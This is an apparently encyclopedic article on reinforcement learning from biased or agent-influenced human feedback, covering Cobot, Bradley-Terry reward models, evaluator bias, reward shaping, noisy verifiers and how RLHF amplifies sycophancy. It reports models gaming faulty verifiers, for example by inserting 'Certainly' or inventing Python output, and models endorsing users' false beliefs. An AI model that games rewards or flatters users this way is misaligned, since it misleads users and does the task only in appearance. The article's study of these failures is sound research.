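# Reinforcement learning from social feedback that is biased or influenced by the agent

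## What does it mean to treat social feedback as ground truth?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. The rules of a game can supply this reward, but in many other tasks it comes from people, who praise or scold the agent, rate its work, or pick the better of two outputs. Developers train today's chatbots partly on such judgements. These judgements can err in a consistent direction, and the agent's actions can influence them. An agent that treats them as an accurate record of its performance may therefore learn something its designers never wanted.

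*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an early case, a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world dating from 1990 where users talk, play and build rooms. Cobot spent most of its time in a busy public room. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, including staying silent, bringing up sports or politics, starting a word game called a roll call, and introducing two users to each other. Any user could type the verb "reward" or "punish" at it, and playful verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, with less weight. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so at most about 5 percent of its actions were rewarded or punished.

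It is unclear what those events measured. The learning algorithm credited each one to the last action Cobot had initiated itself, but Cobot also answered users who addressed it, and some of them may have been rewarding the answer. The feedback was also uneven. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, while one, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. To keep the most active trainers from determining how Cobot behaved towards everyone else, Isbell and colleagues had it learn separately from each user and combine the results for whoever was in the room.

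The average reward also fell over the five months, although the experiment was meant to raise it. Cobot had nevertheless learned from the feedback. Its policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, which matched the pattern of M's rewards almost perfectly. Isbell and colleagues explain the fall in two ways: users grew bored with tricks that had amused them when new, and users whose tastes Cobot had already learned saw no need to keep rewarding it. Their evidence is better for the second explanation, since User M and another keen trainer both gave less feedback as time went on. The first rests mostly on the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO. Under either explanation, the reward depended on what Cobot had done earlier, so a fall in reward did not mean that Cobot was getting worse.

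### Policies, rewards and regret

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The thermostat starts with a random policy and adjusts it to get more reward.

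The thermostat's actions change the temperature it faces next. When actions don't affect what the agent faces next, the problem is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent has several levers, each with its own average payout, and must find the best one by pulling them. The standard measure of its performance is regret, the reward lost compared with pulling the best lever every time. If one lever pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.4, an agent that pulls the worse one 100 times has a regret of 20. Good bandit algorithms make mistakes less and less often, so their regret grows more slowly than the number of pulls.

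All of this takes the reward as given, as does the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". One example is a robot that collects empty cans, which gets a reward of 1 for each can and perhaps a negative reward when it bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it". Unlike a collected can, which is a fact about the world, yelling expresses somebody's opinion of the robot, and the robot's past conduct may greatly affect who yells and how often.

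### Learning a reward from comparisons

No formula exists for most of what people want from a chatbot, so reinforcement learning from human feedback learns a reward function from people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games as tasks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to score well on the reward model, while contractors compared new clips from the improving agent. Because the reward model scored the rest, people had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's experience,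 which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

Training a language model follows the same steps of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. The procedure normally begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Lambert points out that the problem then looks much like a bandit, because the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole response counts as one action with one score, and the response does not determine the next prompt. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting too far from the starting model, since a policy optimised against the reward model without restraint ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they learn from the same judgements.

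To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In the notation of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If y scores one point more than y′, people should prefer y about 73 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Adding ten points to every response's score changes no prediction, because only the gaps between scores matter.

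The formula allows for people sometimes picking the response with the lower score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, however clear the case. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 and limits even the most lopsided comparison to 95. Random answers move the odds towards even but never make the worse clip the more likely choice, so with enough comparisons the ranking comes out right. Neither the formula nor the 10 percent accounts for an error that pushes most raters the same way.

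### The assumption and its two parts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify what r measures. Christiano and colleagues accurately call it a latent factor that explains the human's judgements, since it stands for whatever influenced the raters, be it accuracy, length or a pleasant tone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the formula as a local approximation and the reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Statisticians often call r the latent reward, but here the term has a stricter meaning. The latent reward, written R*, is how good an action really is by the standard the training is meant to serve, and the agent never observes it. The observed reward is the number the agent trains on, computed from the feedback of evaluators, the people or models who judge the agent's behaviour.

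The ground-truth assumption identifies the two. It holds that observed reward equals latent reward, apart from noise that averages to zero, and that this relation is fixed from outside. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, give a convenient way to write down what could go wrong. Evaluator m, judging action a in state s, reports

R*(s, a) + b_m(s, a) + noise.

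The term b_m is the evaluator's systematic bias, the part of the error that averaging repeated reports does not remove. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer is worth 0.6 and evaluators mark it down by 0.3 because they dislike hearing it. The average of a hundred reports will be somewhere near 0.3, and the average of ten thousand will be very close to it, so more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong value.

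The assumption thus claims that feedback is both unbiased, meaning that b_m is zero, and exogenous, meaning that the agent's behavior does not change how evaluators judge. Either claim can fail alone. For example, if evaluators always overrate long answers by the same amount, whatever the agent has been doing, their feedback is biased but still exogenous, because the agent can exploit their preference for length but cannot change it.

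The other claim is that feedback is exogenous, and it can fail even when the verdicts are unbiased. Suppose the rewards User M typed were fair on average, but M's willingness to type anything depended on how well Cobot had behaved recently. The feedback would then be endogenous, because it would depend on the agent's past actions and not just on the quality of the action being judged. If M began responding less often, an algorithm that records silence as zero would log a falling reward for behaviour that was as good as ever, so the endogenous response rate would bias the observed reward.

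Someone can correct for an exogenous bias by measuring it once against a trusted standard and subtracting it from then on, but if the feedback is endogenous, the correction may go out of date as soon as the agent acts on the corrected feedback.

Ghasemi and Crowley sort evaluators into three kinds. Truthful evaluators have a bias near zero. Sycophantic evaluators have a bias proportional to the agent's policy π, so they give more credit to actions the agent already favors. Adversarial evaluators have a bias of about −C·R*, where R* is the true reward and the constant C measures how strongly they oppose it. Ghasemi and Crowley also count lazy annotators who reward shortcuts as adversarial, so the label doesn't require malice.

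Suppose action A is worth 0.4 and action B 0.6, and a sycophantic evaluator adds a bonus equal to the probability that the agent picks the action. If the agent picks A nine times in ten, A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.7. If it picks B nine times in ten, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5. A scores higher whenever the agent picks it more than 60 percent of the time. Ghasemi and Crowley write b_m as a function of state and action only, which hides that the sycophantic bias also depends on the agent's policy, while the adversarial bias, for a fixed C, does not. The adversarial evaluator reports (1 − C)·R*, so with C at 0.5 the scores shrink to 0.2 and 0.3 and B still ranks first. The order reverses only when C exceeds 1.

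Ghasemi and Crowley use "sycophantic" in an unusual way, to describe an evaluator who flatters the agent. In most writing on language models, sycophancy is the fault of a model that agrees with or flatters a person at the cost of accuracy. These are separate errors, though each can contribute to the other.

When observed reward can differ from latent reward R*, regret can be measured against either one. Latent regret, the loss measured in R*, can keep growing at a steady rate while regret on the observed reward stays low. Ghasemi and Crowley call this lasting loss objective decoupling. A follow-up paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), lets the bias vary by subject, so the same evaluator may be honest about arithmetic and slanted about politics. A single reliability score for that evaluator would be misleading on both subjects.

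### A fourth dogma

Ghasemi and Crowley call the ground-truth assumption "Dogma 4". They state it as the belief that feedback is "an exogenous, immutable ground truth provided by the environment", and they write it as an identity between observed reward and R*. Read literally, this identity rules out even noise. The milder version, which allows zero-mean noise, is more interesting to criticize, because nobody thinks that people are perfectly consistent.

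The number four refers to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which criticises three habits of the field. The first is modelling environments in detail while having no agreed model of an agent, which the paper calls the environment spotlight. The second is treating learning as finding a solution, after which it can stop, when it might instead be endless adaptation. The third is the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals can be well thought of as the maximisation of reward. Ghasemi and Crowley summarise the three inaccurately, keeping the reward hypothesis but replacing the other two with a "Markov hypothesis" and a "scalar hypothesis". Abel and colleagues meant "dogma" mildly, as a nod to the philosopher W. V. Quine, and thought the reward hypothesis hardly deserved the word. Their question about reward was whether a single number can express every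 goal, which is separate from whether evaluators report the right number.

Few practitioners would defend the fourth dogma. Lambert calls the reward signal in learning from human feedback "at best a proxy objective", and practitioners implicitly accept this when they penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. But the training objective still relies on the assumption. The algorithm maximises the reward model's score minus the drift penalty, and neither term represents what evaluators get wrong or how the agent might be affecting them.

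### Computed scores and matters of taste

The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Ghasemi and Crowley accept it for physics simulators, where a program computes how far the robot has walked. It is equally safe for a chess program's wins, and mostly safe for the rewards that developers now use alongside human feedback when a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. A computed score can still measure the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. That reward is exogenous and free of noise, but it differs from the latent reward because the designer made a mistake, which the designer can find by reading the reward rule.

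Human evaluators have no written rule to inspect, and it is hard to check whether training on their feedback has worked. Christiano and colleagues could measure their method's success on tasks with a known score, and for comparison they replaced the human contractors with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. Where no score existed, they could only show videos and ask whether the behaviour looked right, and they note that this is the situation in which the method would be useful. Simulated evaluators are also common in other work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors. In the paper's own study, which had only eight participants, people often gave different ratings to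 behaviour that earned similar scores, while the simulated raters did not. A method that succeeds with simulated raters may therefore have succeeded in a setting where the feedback was ground truth by design.

A deeper objection is that R* may not exist. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about some fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The equation with R* and b_m fits the evidence role well, and it fits the extension role if R* is whatever the designers would have said. It fits the authority role poorly. Coyne observes that someone asked simply which output they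 prefer need not be giving evidence about anything, and if their preference settles the matter, there is nothing for it to be biased against. Abel and colleagues add a related doubt, that some goods may not be comparable. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as incomparable but left those pairs out of the data, so the reward model still ranked everything.

This objection narrows the problem but does not remove it. Whether a drug interaction is dangerous does not depend on how many annotators like the answer. A single chatbot response usually mixes such facts with tone and style, so Coyne recommends collecting judgements on separate dimensions and treating each by its own standard. Even where feedback is the only standard, it can depend on the agent's earlier actions, so it is not exogenous. If a LambdaMOO user's amusement was the only standard for a roll call, then a user who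 grew tired of roll calls made no error in punishing the hundredth one. It was worse than the first because Cobot had already done ninety-nine.

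## What does an agent learn when its evaluators share a fixed bias?

Suppose the agent cannot influence how its evaluators judge. Random error that averages to zero then only slows its learning. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so with enough reports the agent can rank any two actions correctly. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the evaluators share, and if that bias is large enough to give the wrong action the highest average rating, the agent keeps choosing that action.

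### Why the loss keeps growing

Ghasemi and Crowley make this precise in their Proposition 1. Let a* be the truly best action, a_soc the action with the highest average feedback, and Δ the latent reward the agent loses each time it picks a_soc instead of a*. If an algorithm with sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T) trains on the observed reward, and a_soc is not a*, its latent regret grows in proportion to T.

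The proof has four steps, with all quantities as expected values.

1. The agent loses observed reward only when it picks something other than a_soc. Let δ be the smallest amount that such a pick can cost.
2. If the observed regret after T rounds is Reg(T), the agent has made at most Reg(T)/δ such picks.
3. It has therefore picked a_soc at least T − Reg(T)/δ times.
4. Each of those picks costs Δ in latent reward, so the latent regret is at least Δ·(T − Reg(T)/δ). Since Reg(T) grows more slowly than T, this comes ever closer to Δ·T.

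For example, let action A be worth 1 and action B be worth 0, while the feedback averages 1 for A and 1.6 for B. Then Δ is 1 and δ is 0.6. Ghasemi and Crowley use an algorithm whose observed regret is at most a constant times √(T ln T). If the constant is 1, the observed regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 303, so the agent picks A at most 506 times and its latent regret is at least 9,494. An agent that tossed a coin every round would lose only about 5,000. An algorithm that learns better from this feedback loses more latent reward because it picks B more often. After a million rounds, the upper limit on A's share of the picks falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

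The proof requires δ > 0, so only one action can have the highest average feedback. If A and B tied, the latent regret would depend on how the algorithm chose between them. The averages must also stay fixed, which excludes evaluators who give more credit to actions the agent already favours.

The proof is short because it assumes that a_soc and a* differ. The proposition shows that the loss is inevitable once the combined feedback favours the wrong action, but not how often that happens. This is narrower than the claim by Ghasemi and Crowley that objective decoupling is a "structural inevitability" for standard agents in social settings.

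### How much bias it takes

Suppose there are ten evaluators, A is still worth 1, and B is worth 0. A share p of the evaluators adds b to every report on B, and the rest report accurately. The average report on B is then p times b, so the agent prefers B when p times b exceeds 1. This happens if eight evaluators add 2, or if two add 6.

A designer might instead use the median, which for ten reports is the average of the fifth and sixth when sorted by size. The table leaves out random error. A scores 1 in every row, so the agent picks B wherever B scores above 1.

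| Evaluators who overrate B | Amount each adds | Average for B | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A biased majority, which Ghasemi and Crowley emphasise, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the average to mislead the agent. Two extreme evaluators can be enough, while eight mildly biased ones are not. The median misleads the agent when more than half of the evaluators add more than 1, however much more. It is the better choice against a few extreme evaluators, but the last row shows that it can fail where the average succeeds. Both fail when the bias is large and common, and both misled the agent in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations with 80 percent biased evaluators.

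Adversarial evaluators report R* − C·R*. If they make up a share p of all evaluators, the average report is (1 − pC)·R*, which changes sign when pC exceeds 1. Eight adversarial evaluators with C = 2 lower A's score to −0.6, while B's stays at 0. With more than two actions, the whole ranking reverses and the agent learns to pick the worst action, whereas evaluators who overrate a single action can only lead the agent to that action.

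Below the threshold, the ranking stays the same but is harder to detect. Eight adversarial evaluators with a C of 1 reduce A's lead from 1 to 0.2. With the same amount of random error, the agent then needs about 25 times as many reports to be equally sure that A is better.

### Biases that do no harm

A bandit agent only has to find the best action, so a bias does no lasting harm if that action still scores highest. Adding the same constant to every action's score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking. This holds as long as the same mix of evaluators judges every action. If strict raters mostly judge action A and generous ones mostly judge action B, the scores will be biased towards B.

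A fixed bias can do more harm in tasks with many steps. There the agent maximises its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task). A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. If all episodes have the same length, a constant bonus per step adds the same amount to every policy's return, but if the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, the bonus rewards it for prolonging the episode.

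Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 10 in five steps, which ends the episode, and its evaluators add 1 to every step as encouragement. With γ at 0.99, going straight to the goal returns about 14.5, while wandering forever returns 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Without the encouragement, going straight to the goal would return about 9.6 and wandering would return 0.

People tend to give rewards that are too positive. Knox and Stone observed this bias in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and called the resulting difficulty the "positive circuits" problem, which they link to high discount factors. A low discount factor would help the robot. With γ at 0.5, reaching the goal returns about 2.6 and wandering returns 2, so the robot finishes the task. But a reward ten steps away then counts for about a thousandth of its value, so the agent can hardly plan ahead.

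Evaluators who are too critical create the opposite incentive, which is to end the episode early. Suppose every step gives a reward of -1, and a goal twenty steps away gives +10. A robot that doesn't discount future rewards gets a higher total reward by stepping into a nearby pit that gives -5 and ends the episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses this incentive in a landing task by giving only negative rewards, because episodes in that task usually end in success.

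Comparing clips of the same length leaves the constant undetermined, since a fixed bonus per frame cancels. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the end of an episode can reveal the task, but this also made the unknown constant harmless.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses are harmless even when the agent controls the length of the episode. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published the main result on these bonuses, known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

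F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the policy does not influence the starting state s₀, and that the term for the final state vanishes in an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that terminal states must have zero potential. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

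An evaluator who praises a robot for each step towards its goal, and scolds it equally for each step back, comes close to this. With γ at 1, a step forward followed by a step back earns a total of zero. If the evaluator only praises, the same two steps earn a positive total, and the robot can keep collecting reward by repeating them. With γ below 1, the bonuses around a loop need not add up to zero, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can raise its return by looping.

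The same formula explains the trouble with constant encouragement. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state, because 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. This is harmless if the task never ends. But when a task does end, the terminal state must have a potential of zero, so the bonus for the final step would have to be 100. Evaluators who add their usual 1 therefore give the agent 99 too little for finishing.

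The theorem's converse is that, apart from a constant and a positive rescaling, no other bonus that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing is known about the task. In a particular task, many other biases may still leave the best policy unchanged, as the ten evaluators showed. Designers can choose a bonus that fits the formula, but people who give feedback have no reason to follow it.

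### Correcting random errors

Random errors don't always average to zero. An evaluator who marks actions 1 or 0 can only err downwards on a good action and upwards on a bad one. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe such errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true reward level leads to each reported level. Let e₁ be the chance that evaluators report a true 1 as 0, and e₀ the chance that they report a true 0 as 1. The correction replaces each report with

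(report − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.3, a reported 1 becomes 1.4 and a reported 0 becomes −0.6. Good actions then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so the corrected rewards are right on average. They also vary more, so the agent needs more samples. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)², which is 4 in this example and 100 if both error rates are 0.45. When the rates add up to 1, the reports contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

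A simple bandit doesn't need this correction. Its uncorrected rewards averaged 0.8 for good actions and 0.3 for bad ones, which is the true reward rescaled and shifted, so the ranking was already right. The shift matters when the agent controls the length of the episode. In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, for up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues turned some of these rewards into −1. Once more than half of the rewards are −1, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent does best to drop the pole early. At a noise level of 0.7 on their scale, a deep learning agent averaged 17 points without correction and 186 when the rewards were corrected using known error rates.

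The scale can also matter with verifiers, the programs or models that mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) define J as the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their analysis of random errors, right answers eventually take over if J is positive and wrong answers if J is negative, while the size of J affects only how fast this happens. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning also reversed at J = 0.

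*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because its analysis includes a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. Random errors shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers but not the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy, even with unlimited time. The paper's correction restores the reward's weight relative to the penalty.

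To estimate a reward model's error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues took about 1,500 school mathematics problems with known answers and made half of the answers wrong. One reward model accepted 2 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of the right ones. With these estimates, the correction raised a small language model's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 percent.

Without known answers, Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by taking the most common report on an action as its true reward and counting the other reports as errors. At a 30 percent error rate, their correction using these estimates raised the combined score on five Atari games by 81 percent, although it made no real difference in one game and cut the score in another by a third. The method requires that a given state and action always have the same true reward. Otherwise the agent cannot tell a reward that really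 varies from a constant one that evaluators report unreliably.

A majority vote also fails if most evaluators share a bias. When eight of the ten evaluators add 2 to B's reward, the vote puts B's true reward at 2, and the two accurate evaluators appear mistaken. Methods that weight evaluators by their estimated reliability can fail for the same reason. Every method has to assume something about the errors, because Everitt and colleagues proved that without such an assumption, corrupted rewards can mislead any agent.

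The confusion matrix can describe errors that change the ranking of actions as well as errors that harmlessly rescale rewards. With three or more reward levels, evaluators who often report an excellent action as terrible can rank it below a mediocre one. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards and includes errors that change which policy is best.

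### Errors with a pattern

Wang's main model and the analysis of J both assume that, for a given true reward, the chance of an error does not depend on what the agent did. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when it does. They trained two language models on decimal arithmetic using verifiers with deliberate faults. With an accurate verifier, both models went from about 20 percent correct to 90 percent. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

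Verifiers that wrongly rejected answers with a certain feature also caused only a delay, because the models could learn to avoid the feature. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one of the models switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it, and their accuracy plateaued at a lower level. Right and wrong answers earned the same reward, a tie that the proof of Proposition 1 excludes. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, which ruined their arithmetic.

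The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that fell within a set tolerance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then restricted the tolerance to one side, so the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers. The models ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided tolerance taught them to aim consistently too high or too low. A developer who checks a verifier on the starting model's answers can therefore find few errors and still get a bad result, because training makes the wrong answers that the verifier accepts more common.

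## How does a small bias in comparisons grow during training?

In a later stage of chatbot training, developers use people's comparisons of the chatbot's answers. Bias in these comparisons means that raters choose the agreeable answer over the accurate one somewhat too often. Training can turn this slight preference for agreement into a large change in how often the model agrees, even if the model cannot change the raters' tastes.

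Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how such a preference among raters affects the finished model. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adding that the answer is probably yes. Each answer either endorses the belief (A = 1) or does not (A = 0). They define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the false belief on such prompts.

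### From raters to rewards

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. A comparison between two agreeing answers shows which of them raters like better, but not how agreeing answers rank against corrections, and a comparison between two corrections has the same limit. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can create a reward gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic,

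B = the average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and both answers come from the model as it was before this stage of training (the base model). The quantity being averaged is the log-odds. It is 0 when raters are evenly split, about 0.2 when 55 percent prefer agreement, 1 when 73 percent do, and −1 when 27 percent do.

Taking the log-odds of a share of choices reverses the Bradley-Terry formula and recovers the difference in score. So if the raters' choices fit the formula and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections.

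B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose that four fifths of the agreeing answers are plausible and win 73 percent of their comparisons with corrections, which is a log-odds of about 1. The rest are absurd and win about once in 400, which is a log-odds of about −6. Agreeing answers then win 59 percent of all comparisons with corrections, but B is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. To fit the absurd answers' losses, the reward model has to give them very low scores, which lowers the average score of agreeing answers.

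Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model scores corrections 0.07 higher on average. The preferences are circular: b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, so the fit is a compromise that also depends on comparisons within each group.

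They also prove how large B must be to survive such a misfit. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and let all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The mean reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, the amount subtracted is 0.22. A gap in favour of agreement is then certain if raters prefer agreement in 73 percent of every kind of mixed pair, but not if they prefer it in 55 percent. A reward model can also have a bias that its raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models tend to favour answers with certain features, including sycophancy, length and vagueness, and that their scores match human preferences poorly on these features.

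### From rewards to behaviour

The next stage trains the model to score well while penalising it for drifting from the base model. Shapira and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the new policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their β measures optimisation pressure, so a larger β allows more drift. Most papers use β for the weight on the penalty itself, which is the inverse. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, for example, set that weight to 0.2, which would be a β of 5 in the notation used here.

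If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)).

Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling divides by Z, the base model's average of exp(βr). The new rate of agreement is the base model's average of A·exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives the covariance theorem:

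change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, computed over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have the larger factors. For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β·Cov(A, r). If the base model agrees with probability p, this equals

β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap).

Suppose that the base model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that every agreeing answer outscores every correction by the same gap. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by exp(β × gap). If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73 percent of pairs with one answer of each kind, the gap is about 1. At β = 1, training then multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 54 percent.

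| Raters prefer agreement in | Reward gap | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 2 | Rate at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of mixed pairs | 1 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| 45% | −0.2 | 26% | 22% | 14% |

The result depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a preference one fifth as strong has the same effect under five times the pressure. The first-order formula is accurate when this product is small. For the 55 percent preference at β = 1, it predicts a rise of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 4.2 points, and the exact figure is 4.4. In the last row, the same mechanism makes the model less sycophantic because the raters slightly prefer correction.

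Because of the factor p(1 − p), training amplifies a habit the base model already has. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, a base model that endorses the belief 1 percent of the time ends up endorsing it only 2.7 percent of the time.

When rewards vary within each group, the mean gap B predicts whether the rate rises or falls only under weak pressure, so a negative B doesn't rule out amplification. In the example with the absurd answers, B was −0.4. The rate falls from 30 to 29.9 percent at β = 0.1, but rises to 48 percent at β = 1. At that pressure, training almost eliminates the absurd answers, so their low scores no longer offset the plausible ones' higher scores.

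Shapira and colleagues show that a few high-scoring corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 percent of corrections score 0 and 5 percent score 3. Agreement rises from 30 to 37 percent at β = 1, then falls to 13 percent at β = 2, because the exponential factor gives more weight to the high-scoring corrections as β increases.

### Choosing the best of several answers

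Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the base model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement then changes by

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. With N at 16, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely as before, while an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

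Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If every answer that agrees with the user scores even slightly higher than every correction, the method returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If 30 percent of individual answers agree with the user, agreement rises to 51 percent for N = 2, 76 percent for N = 4 and 94 percent for N = 8. A 55 percent preference among raters does as much harm as a 73 percent preference if the reward model learns the preference perfectly.

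Scores usually overlap, which weakens the effect. When this base model gives two answers, both agree 9 percent of the time and exactly one agrees 42 percent of the time. If the agreeing answer scores higher in 55 percent of these mixed pairs, best-of-2 raises the rate of agreement only to 32 percent. Absurd answers do little to limit the increase, because a very low score loses no more often than a slightly low one. In the example with absurd answers, the agreeing answer scores higher in 80 percent of the mixed pairs, so best-of-2 raises agreement to 43 percent even though B is negative.

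### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a published test set. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model to support the user or to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

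These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but they gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent. That share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when users challenged the model.

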